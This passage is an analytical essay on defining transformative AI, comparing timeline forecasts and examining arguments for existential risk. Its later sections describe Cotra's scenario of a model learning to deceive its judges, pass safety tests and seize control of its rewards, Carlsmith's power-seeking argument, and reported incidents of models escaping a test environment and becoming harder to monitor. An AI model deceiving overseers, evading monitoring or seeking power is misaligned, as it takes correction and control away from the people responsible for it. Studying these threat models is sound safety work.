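But adding up small losses doesn't show that society has been transformed. If a billion people each lost one minute a day to a bad keyboard, the total would be about 1,900 years of human time every day, but their lives would be almost unchanged. Irreversibility can plausibly be nearly the whole reason a change counts as transformative only when the change takes away people's ability to make other changes, as a regime that nobody could ever remove might do. Even then, it matters that the regime controls something important.

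The requirement also excludes serious problems that people can reduce. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, on the grounds that humanity has made much progress against such bias in the past century. This makes sense for the long-term path of society, but the harm may well be permanent for a person who loses a job or goes to prison because of a biased system.

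Whether a change is reversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Suppose two rival states have both adopted autonomous weapons. Each could scrap its own within a year, but neither will do so while the other keeps them. The change is reversible if the two governments count as one "motivated group", but that group may never form. The definition refers to the will that is available, which suggests judging reversibility by the agreements governments could realistically reach. This would require forecasting diplomacy as well as assessing the technology.

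Any judgement that a change is irreversible is also provisional, because later methods may be able to reverse it. The highest level includes AI that reverses trends previously thought practically irreversible, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of entrenched inequalities left by colonialism. If AI could end those inequalities, they were irreversible only with the means available before it. The same could be true of changes that AI itself causes. A loss of skills that looks permanent in 2026 might be easy to repair with the teaching methods of 2050.

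### Why the levels refer to potential

All three levels cover AI "with potential" to bring about the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this wording because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will do to society. A definition that applied only after the effects had appeared would be of little use to people who want to prepare for them.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require only that the effect be possible. Karnofsky's similar phrase, "potential future AI that precipitates a transition", requires the AI to cause the transition, because "potential" there describes the AI, which doesn't exist yet. Convergence Analysis returned to a stricter wording, requiring that AI "causes" the change.

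The drawback of the word "potential" is that almost anything has some. If one system has a 60% chance of changing society irreversibly and another has a 1% chance, both have the potential to do so. The definition sets no minimum probability, no deadline and no limit on how much help from other inventions is allowed. The steam engines that pumped water out of mines in the early 18th century had the potential to lead to railways, but only together with better engines, cheap iron and heavy investment.

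A technology's potential to cause irreversible change also depends on the society that uses it. In the 2019 version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote that widespread surveillance was already technologically possible with enough money, and that whether it would irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments depended more on politics than on technology. The same cameras and software could have that potential in a country with weak courts but not in one where judges can order the police to turn them off.

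They also thought that existing or near-future systems could have narrowly transformative effects, so AI may have reached their lowest level before it had irreversibly changed anything. Reaching that level is a useful warning for planners, but it doesn't show that irreversible change has happened.

### Can a single technology do it?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noticed a problem with the highest level. Its historical counterparts are whole revolutions, while those of the lower levels are particular technologies. They found no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has produced a change at the highest level by itself. Historians disagree, for example, about how much steam power, the obvious candidate, contributed to the Industrial Revolution.

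A scheme by Robert Ayres, which they cite in the 2019 version, shows why. It divides modern history into five technological transformations, two of which make up the first Industrial Revolution. Industry turned from water power to coal between about 1770 and 1800, then applied steam power to textiles and railways between about 1825 and 1850. Factories, railways and engines each made the others more valuable.

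The paper also describes steam power and the domestication of plants as the technologies that drove the two revolutions, at least at first. This is consistent with the finding about single technologies, because a technology can begin a change that it couldn't complete alone.

They reply that AI is arguably an underlying method rather than a single technology, and that it leads to a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. This cluster could therefore do what earlier clusters have done.

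The reply removes the historical objection, but it doesn't explain why AI might go further than electricity. Electricity also led to a cluster of technologies, including lamps, motors and telephones, and they place it on the middle level. The best candidate for an explanation is Karnofsky's point that AI can do research, which no lamp or motor could. Treating AI as a cluster also makes the threshold easier to reach, because people then credit "AI" with everything in the cluster, while they don't usually credit "steam power" with cotton-spinning machines that ran on water.

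### How much people depend on AI in 2026

AI has spread widely. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September, or about one person in seven. According to CTV News, the company had 900 million in late February, so the number grew by a third in seven months.

A weekly user, however, is anyone who uses the service at least once a week, so a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who works with AI all day. Sina's Chinese-language report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives more informative figures from the same event. More than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, equal to about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's products were also used by 2.5 million businesses.

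Outages on 3 September gave some evidence of how much people depended on these services. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at about the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual, although outages of single services are common. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, added Google's Gemini to the list and remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour, with more errors later, and that some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Claude recovered by 9:16 a.m. California time. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

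If the electricity had failed across the same countries that morning, lifts, traffic lights and card payments would have stopped at once. This suggests that people depended much less on AI than on electricity. But the AI outage affected only some users and lasted only hours, so most of them could wait. It is little evidence of what would happen if the services disappeared for a year.

Dependence on AI seems to be growing. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, which collects users' reports of faulty services. Ookla counted the days on which an AI service in the United States received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across four services, it found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

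These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days and ChatGPT for only two, so most of the rise reflects problems at one service. Ookla also defined "usual" as the median over the whole period of more than 15 months, so if a service gained many users, reports in the later months would exceed that median even if it failed no more often than before. The figures do show that more people notice and complain when AI stops working.

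The AI of 2026 very probably has the potential to reach the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, that of electricity, since more than a billion people already use it for a wide range of purposes. Its actual effects have not reached that level. A key indicator they give is a pervasive rise in productivity, and economists have not found one that large. Programming is probably the strongest candidate for a completed change on the narrow level, because AI now writes much of the code, but it's unclear whether that change is irreversible.

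### Who could still undo it

Most people could stop using AI tomorrow without much difficulty. A business could also return to its old methods if it still employed people who knew them, though its competitors might then undercut it. An AI company can withdraw any model whose weights it hasn't published, but its customers could move to a rival.

A government has more power and could close the data centres on its territory and ban AI services, so that people there would lose access to the largest models. It couldn't close data centres abroad or delete every copy of a published model. Several governments acting together could stop most large-scale use, because the biggest models need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are both hard to hide. As of 2026, governments have the resources to do this but are unwilling to.

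Some changes are already irreversible. No government could erase the world's knowledge that large neural networks can write software and prove theorems, or the proofs they have produced.

The other changes will become harder to reverse if people lose the skills that AI replaces. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about bomb designers applies to any profession that relies on tacit knowledge. Suppose translators work for 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and firms stop training new ones in 2026. Half would still be working in 2046 and could teach others. By 2066 all of them would have retired, and a country that wanted human translators again would have to rebuild the profession largely from books and recordings.

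## When the threshold counts as crossed, and what forecasts of it mean

Anyone who forecasts transformative AI has to decide which event the date refers to. The definitions in use point to at least four: somebody builds a system with the necessary abilities, people use it widely, its effects show up in statistics, and people lose the ability to steer the outcome. These events could all happen within a year or be decades apart.

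### One history, four correct dates

Suppose a laboratory builds a system in 2030 that can do most of the world's paid work without help, for the same price as a human worker. In 2033, governments put the system in charge of testing its own successors, and from then on nobody can find out what aims those successors have, or withdraw them. Most companies don't use the system until 2036, because they first have to rewrite their software, reorganise their staff and wait for robots. World economic growth first passes 20% a year in 2041.

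| Year | Event | Who would call this the arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The system exists | Someone who uses Karnofsky's work condition |
| 2033 | People can no longer correct the course of events | Someone whose main concern is preventing a catastrophe |
| 2036 | Most companies use the system | Someone who thinks only AI in use can transform anything |
| 2041 | Growth passes 20% | Someone who waits for the statistics |

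Four people could have predicted these four dates in 2026, and all of them would have been right. A newspaper that averaged their answers would have printed 2035, which matches none of the four dates. A government that heard only the last forecast and planned to have its safety rules ready by 2041 would be eight years late.

Wide use has to come after the system exists, but people could lose control of AI at any point, even before 2030 if they mishandled weaker systems.

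*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the view that AGI is basically here already and asks what people's "timelines" now refer to. It mentions a point of no return and some level of superintelligence as candidates, and adds that people almost never measure timelines by the actions they can still take.

### Settled before it is visible

In a footnote to his 2019 note for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation saw a decent chance that, within a few decades, developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It didn't necessarily expect the impact itself to have happened by then. He compared this to 1810, when most effects of the Industrial Revolution had not yet happened but may already have been all but guaranteed.

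A statistician in 1810 would have found little evidence in his own figures, because world output per person had barely begun to rise. Only later generations could have made the claim about 1810.

"Locked in" here means that a huge impact has become inevitable, which is milder than a loss of control. By 1810 it may have been too late to prevent industrial growth, but people could still decide how young the factory workers would be, how long they would work and whether they could vote. Similarly, people could still have plenty of influence over what kind of impact AI has after a huge impact is locked in.

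### The point of no return

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the moment forecasters should care about is the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which may well come before economic growth speeds up. Kokotajlo calls this day the point of no return, though he thinks people would probably lose their influence gradually rather than in a single day. The loss could begin when a company deploys a dangerous system, when it finishes training the system, or years earlier.

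His argument has four steps:

1. Faster growth would be an effect of new AI abilities. Other possible causes, such as fusion power or space mining, are unlikely to speed up the world economy in the next 20 years.
2. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of new AI abilities.
3. The abilities needed for each may differ, and so may the delay between having the abilities and seeing the effect.
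4. Anyone who expects the two events to come together therefore has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

Suppose that in 2031 AI gains the abilities needed to speed up economic growth, but building the factories and robots takes six years, so growth speeds up in 2037. If AI gains the abilities that could end human control in 2033, and the consequences take only a year, the point of no return comes in 2034, before growth speeds up, even though the abilities behind it arrived later. If the delays were swapped, growth would speed up in 2032 and the point of no return would come in 2039.

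So far the argument shows only that the dates needn't match. To show that the point of no return has a reasonable chance of coming first, Kokotajlo describes several kinds of scenario:

- Cost: Speeding up the world economy means doing the work of a great many people, so AI has to be cheaper than they are. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be enough to win political power.
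- Speed: New products and factories take years, while political struggles and wars can end sooner.
- Weak opposition: AI with harmful aims wouldn't have to defeat humanity. It might only need decision-makers to ignore the small group of people calling for more safeguards. People who dismiss the risk could also use weaker AI to win that argument themselves.
- Secrecy: Rival powers might keep their best AI off the market, so that it did little for growth.
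- Worse public reasoning: AI built to persuade could leave societies much less able to solve the problem.
- Destruction: Causing a catastrophe might simply be easier than speeding up the world economy.
- Very rapid progress: AI research could advance so quickly that a dangerous system arrived before companies had finished putting its harmless predecessors to use.

The weak-link models from the debate about growth give this list some support. If output depends on the tasks AI does worst, AI could be far better than people at strategy or persuasion for years while a lack of machines that can rewire old buildings held back economic growth. The list doesn't show how likely any of these scenarios is.

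### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its trend since antiquity. The usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution is 1760, and growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. In his view, nobody in the year 1000 could have told whether Western culture, Eastern culture or neither would dominate the world, but by 1700 the answer was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do little about it. Conquest could also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years.

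The example is strong for the Americas, where people lost control long before they could have seen it coming in growth statistics. It is weaker for Asia. In 1700 the Qing and Mughal empires governed well over a third of the world's population, and no European state could have conquered either. One could reasonably date the point of no return there to the mid-18th century or later, much closer to the start of industrial growth. Epidemics also did much of the damage in the Americas, so the speed of those conquests is weaker evidence of what a modest technological lead can achieve.

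Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, which he calls far from perfect, and he is unsure what the historical counterpart of misaligned AI would be. He doesn't regard his arguments as conclusive, and he thinks the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or even years after it. That uncertainty is part of his case, because it makes growth a poor indicator whichever comes first.

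### What he says to his critics

One objection is that every indicator is imperfect, and world output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one, and he is optimistic that people can find better indicators. His preference is reasonable for deciding what to worry about but less helpful for settling a bet, since two people could disagree about whether the point of no return had passed even after it had.

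Critics also argue that we should expect big commercial uses of AI before any point of no return, so their absence in 2020 was evidence that that point was not close. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks the stock-market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world output, presumably because investors pay for profits they expect.

The hardest objection for him is that AI may have several ways to cause a point of no return but has many more ways to be economically useful, so some acceleration in growth should come first. He replies that faster growth requires AI to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then the automated tasks might well include enough of the dangerous ones. So the objection isn't decisive, but the 30% is only an illustration, and he offers no evidence about which tasks would be automated by then.

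### The case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning from economic growth. As Kokotajlo reports, Christiano defines a slow takeoff roughly as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would average 19% a year during the four-year doubling. This is slow only in relative terms, but it would give governments several years in which AI's effects were obvious.

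Christiano was not persuaded by Kokotajlo's argument. He thinks companies can develop and release AI products much faster than they could older technologies. One generation of AI would then affect the economy before a much stronger one replaced it.

In a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. At the 20% stage, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. That would be a very visible warning, but his model leaves out the delay between developing AI and deploying it.

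Suppose AI could do 20% of cognitive work in 2030 and all of it in 2033. If companies take one year to adopt it, the extra output begins to appear in 2031, two years before AI can do everything. If they take five years, the extra output begins to appear in 2035, which is too late to serve as a warning. If AI instead took 20 years to go from 20% to all cognitive work, even a five-year delay would leave 15 years to react. The amount of warning therefore depends largely on how fast companies adopt AI compared with how fast laboratories improve it. So far the evidence favours Kokotajlo's view, because models improved greatly up to 2026 while economists found only modest effects on output.

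Non-economic events can also serve as warnings. Kokotajlo thinks the speed of a takeoff should be judged mainly by non-economic signs, such as whether smaller failures come first and whether many more people become worried about AI. Some of this has happened. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its model Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious but still released the model.

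### Can people apply the definition before the fact?

One objection to defining transformative AI by its impact is that people can apply the definition only in hindsight, when it is too late to prepare. The objection seems especially strong if even the Industrial Revolution did not show up in the statistics of 1810.

Cotra's wording is meant to get around this. She asks how fast the economy would grow if people used the AI everywhere it was profitable, so "transformative" describes what the AI is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that the developers of a powerful system might decide not to sell it and use it for something else, such as a military advantage. The growth would then never appear in the statistics, although the AI could have caused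 it.

People can't test an AI system's effect on the world economy in a small trial, so they have to measure what the system can do, find out what it costs and put the results into an economic model. The answer depends heavily on the model. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the gain from unlimited cognitive work went from 19% of GDP to more than a tripling when they assumed that tasks could more easily replace one another. Two economists could therefore agree on everything an AI system can do and still disagree about whether it is transformative, but they could at least debate this before the transformation happened.

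Davidson makes the condition more definite with the word "readily". By his definition, AI can readily do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. Suppose an insurer could automate its claims department for $1 million and save $3 million a year. AI can readily do the work if the change would take eight months, but not yet if it would take three years, however capable the model is. Someone could check this for a sample of companies without waiting for national statistics.

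Another way to avoid hindsight is to ask what a well-informed user would choose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this with a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches this milestone when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company's managers could say today which they would choose.

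Because these conditions define transformative AI by what it is able to do, a system could meet them without transforming anything, and the claim that a transformation will follow is a further prediction.

### What the forecasts of 2016 and 2020 predicted

In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. Because the forecast is about development, it could come true before the economy had changed at all. Someone could accept it and still think that transformative AI probably won't exist by 2036. Even so, Muehlhauser described the forecast as "very contentious" in 2019. In his 2021 blog series, Karnofsky put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

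Cotra's 2020 report gave the well-known median of 2050. She started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 simple calculations a second. She then estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI model of that size with modern methods, and when someone would be able to afford it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she described the result as a 50% chance that enough computing power would be available by 2050. The date is therefore for when the training run becomes affordable, which she used as a stand-in for the arrival of AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast.

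By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she thought it more likely that AI could start the transformation without learning unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She had originally given a lot of weight to the idea that AI would need this ability, which could be very expensive to train. If a model gets useful feedback once an hour instead of once a second, a naive estimate is that training takes 3,600 times as much computing power. She later reasoned that a system without this ability, but which had seen far more code than any human programmer, could speed up AI research, and that this might be enough. If the field still needed ten years of research in 2040, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to one year.

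Cotra said she had "in some sense" lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the ten-year shift comes from a change in the event she was forecasting. The rest reflects new beliefs about the world, including her expectation that early AI products would attract more investment and so speed up progress.

People still argue about Cotra's 2050 figure. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, treated it as a forecast of AGI, called the reasoning behind it absurd and said beliefs like it had misdirected Open Philanthropy's funding. The researcher Matthew Barnett replied in a comment on 25 December 2025 that Cotra had forecast something much more specific, a tenfold acceleration of growth. He thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for that acceleration, and his own median was around 2045.

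Barnett is right that most definitions of AGI set a lower bar. But slow adoption can't justify Cotra's date of 2050, because her condition concerns the growth AI would produce if everyone who could profit from it used it. Anyone who defends that date has to believe that the AI of the 2030s would fail to produce growth of 20–30% even then.

### Recent forecasts

The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's president believes his company has already reached AGI. In October Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911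 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Hassabis's forecast dates the arrival of AGI, not the end of the transformation that would follow. In June, when he still expected AGI in three to five years, he predicted ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, with a century of change in a decade (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). If AGI arrived in 2029 and the change took ten years, the transformation would be complete in 2039.

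Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower bar that he calls "minimal AGI", an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. Full AGI could also match exceptional human achievements, such as developing new scientific theories.

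Outside the companies, the dates are much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
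- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it matches.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecast was very uncertain, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of after 2065.

The 50% chance of it happening by 2050 assumes that it happens at all. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if one draws a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate, because each figure is a median across many people.

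| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | AI that sets off a change like the Industrial Revolution | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that could make growth ten times as fast | 50% by 2050, later revised to 2040 |
| Barnett, 2025 | The same | 50% by about 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
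| Hassabis, 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people can | 50% by 2028 |

Every forecast in the table is about what AI will be able to do. None gives a date for wide use, for effects in the statistics or for the point of no return.

The institute's panel also forecast impact, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact in 2040 would match that of electricity, a 24% chance that it would match agriculture and an 11% chance that it would match the rise of humans. Adding the two highest levels gives a 35% chance of something close to transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense by 2040.

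The same panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The experts may agree with Karnofsky that AI can transform the world before it can do everything people can. But the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull upwards, while the 20% comes from medians, so the different methods may explain part of the gap.

### Definitions or disagreement?

In two examples, changing the definition moves the same person's forecast by three to ten years. Legg puts three to six years between minimal and full AGI. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected US growth to pass 5% between 2035 and 2040, five to ten years before his date for Cotra's much higher threshold.

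Forecasts of the same event can differ because people disagree about the world. On the same podcast, Ege Erdil expected US growth to pass 5% only between 2055 and 2060, about 20 years later than Barnett. Both were forecasting a published statistic, so the definition can't explain the gap. Erdil thinks common sense, physical work and acting independently are much harder for AI than mathematics or programming. He thinks the long time these abilities took to evolve suggests that they are very complex.

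The 22-year gap between Legg's forecast of 2028 and the institute's experts' forecast of 2050 comes partly from different definitions, but mostly from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. If the experts' milestone is about as hard as Legg's full AGI, the difference in definitions accounts for at most six years, or roughly a quarter of the gap. The requirements about price and commercial availability might add a little more.

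Hassabis's forecast is an even clearer case, because a difference in definition can't explain his earlier date. He expects AGI some two decades sooner, yet a system that could work out general relativity from the physics of 1911 would be at least as impressive as one that met the institute's definition.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether forecasts differ because people disagree about timing or because they mean different things by AGI. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which he and seven colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute plotted their beliefs about when AGI would arrive. Half of their medians fell in 2034 or 2035, but the full range ran from 2024 to 2079. Ord doesn't say how they defined AGI, so some of that 55-year spread may come from different ideas of what counts as AGI.

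Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying what AI can do and asking what would follow. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, under several hypothetical conditions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, set up the survey because people disagreed about whether AI that automated AI research would transform the economy. If people still disagree after accepting the same hypothetical, the disagreement isn't due to different definitions of AGI.

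Forecasts also change as evidence comes in. Among the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The recent record of forecasts is evidence against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had too. The institute's own survey, for example, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already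 measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

According to Todd, company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have been about right. If AGI likewise took one to three times as long as the two to three years Hassabis predicted, it would arrive between 2028 and 2035. This extrapolates a long way from short-range forecasts, and people who correctly predict the next benchmark result may still be wrong about when AI will gain the last few abilities it lacks. Still, even 2035 is 15 years before the experts' median forecast.

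## The argument from transformative AI to existential risk

People who conclude from the possibility of transformative AI that humanity faces an existential risk rely on four premises, which one can call the timing, power, catastrophe and preparation premises:

- Timing: transformative AI may well arrive within decades, or sooner.
- Power: it would have enough power to settle humanity's long-run future, or would give that power to whoever controls it.
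- Catastrophe: a non-negligible share of the possible outcomes are existential catastrophes.
- Preparation: work that people do beforehand can change the odds.

If all four are true, reducing the risk deserves high priority, even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, and a research programme could remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.05 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 4 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

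Karnofsky's 2016 post estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was moderately confident in that estimate, but highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. In a companion post, he made the case for funding work on the risks, arguing that the stakes were very high, that few other funders were working on the problem, and that researchers could already do something useful. He worried about accidents, including a loss of control over AI, and about people misusing it.

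Karnofsky's 2021 series *The Most Important Century* did more to support the power premise. He argued that PASTA, his name for AI that automates research, could soon lead to technologies that most people expect only in the distant future, including "digital people" (computer simulations of human minds). Digital rulers wouldn't grow old as today's rulers do, or have to depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, because whoever ran the computers could control the whole environment in which digital people lived. Choices made at the start could therefore last for a very long time.

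### What the word "transformative" contributes

The argument's stakes are high because transformative AI is defined as causing a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which would affect nearly everyone. But the definition covers good changes as well as bad ones, so it includes both AI that doubled healthy lifespans and ended poverty and AI that killed everyone. We therefore can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from the fact that transformative AI is coming, and the catastrophe premise needs separate support.

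The power premise doesn't follow directly from the definition either. The Industrial Revolution changed the world, but nobody in 1800 could have decided how it would turn out, because its effects came from the choices of millions of inventors, employers, workers and voters. An AI transition of the same size might be equally beyond anyone's control. To reach the power premise, one has to add that a few people or AI systems would hold much of the power, or that early decisions would be very hard to reverse. Karnofsky tries to support the second claim with his account of digital people.

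### One word with two thresholds

The argument can also go wrong if "transformative" changes meaning between premises. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" for AI that could match the impact of electricity, and "radically transformative" for AI that could match the impact of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI very probably already has the potential to match electricity, so the timing premise is easy to accept at that level. But electricity never gave anyone the power to settle humanity's future. The power premise is plausible only for radically transformative AI, or AI with even greater impact, and the timing of that is much less certain.

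Someone who switches between a lower and a higher threshold for transformative AI can combine the higher probability of the smaller change with the stakes of the larger one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 70% chance that AI's impact in 2040 would at least match that of electricity, but only a 35% chance that it would at least match that of agriculture. Suppose that a change on the scale of agriculture would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk from such changes is then 3.5%, but someone who mistakenly applied the 10% to the electricity threshold would get 7%.

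Convergence Analysis, whose definition of transformative AI would also fit electricity, comes close to this mistake. The group argues that if such AI is two years away, the world may need "immediate and drastic global action to prevent calamity". Some of its examples would justify that, such as AI that helps someone release a virus that kills nearly everyone. Another example, AI that ends poverty through cheap energy, would not. The urgency comes from the dangerous examples, which the definition doesn't distinguish from the others.

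### How ordinary training could lead to a takeover

In 2022, Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, gave one of the most detailed accounts of why things might go wrong. She argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold:

- Companies race to build the most powerful AI they can, without pausing before it could defeat humanity.
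- Existing training methods are enough to produce AI that can do frontier research by itself.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She considered the assumption about training methods plausible. She adopted the other two to find out what would happen without special precautions, and did not claim that they were true.

Her example is an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, which has Alex try many kinds of task and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The rewards come from human judges and automatic measures such as game scores.

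The problem arises because human judges make mistakes. Suppose Alex does 1,000 tasks, and in 20 of them the judges would prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth. A model that is always honest earns the full reward on 980 tasks, while one that is honest except in those 20 cases earns it on all 1,000, so training favours the second model. Cotra calls the second model's behaviour "playing the training game".

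To play the training game well, Alex has to understand its own situation, including who is judging it and what they believe. Cotra expects training to produce this understanding because it helps Alex earn rewards. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's political views affect grades.

Magma's engineers can look for deception and penalise it. If they find 15 of 20 cases of deception, Alex may learn to be honest in general, or it may learn to be honest only where the engineers are likely to check. Both lessons fit the 15 corrections equally well. Eventually Alex passes every safety test the engineers can devise, and they can't tell which lesson it learned.

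Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on real research. Technology advances so quickly that people no longer understand much of what the copies are doing. Pleasing people had been the best way to earn rewards, but the copies could now earn more by seizing control of the rewards themselves. Cotra argues that control would help even if Alex had some other aim, because it brings freedom, security and resources. If people stopped an attempt in time and penalised it, Alex might learn to wait for a better opportunity.

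Cotra thought progress would more likely be slower than in this scenario, with the work divided among more specialised models. The least secure step in her argument is the inference from how Alex is trained to what it wants. Training rewards Alex only for what happens within each task, so it might learn to do what judges like without wanting anything afterwards. Cotra replies that a takeover would serve most possible goals. This is convincing for ambitious, long-term goals, but an AI system that only wanted to finish its current task would have less to gain from a takeover.

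Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to sufficiently powerful AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Many people disagree, and according to another Cold Takes post, estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to 99%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

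The best-known attempt to put a number on this risk is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

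Carlsmith's central idea is that a capable planner has a reason to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He contrasts a power-seeking AI system, which would work against the people trying to stop it, with an ordinary industrial accident such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

He is more cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. He points out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

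Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones are true:

| Claim | Probability | Chance that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
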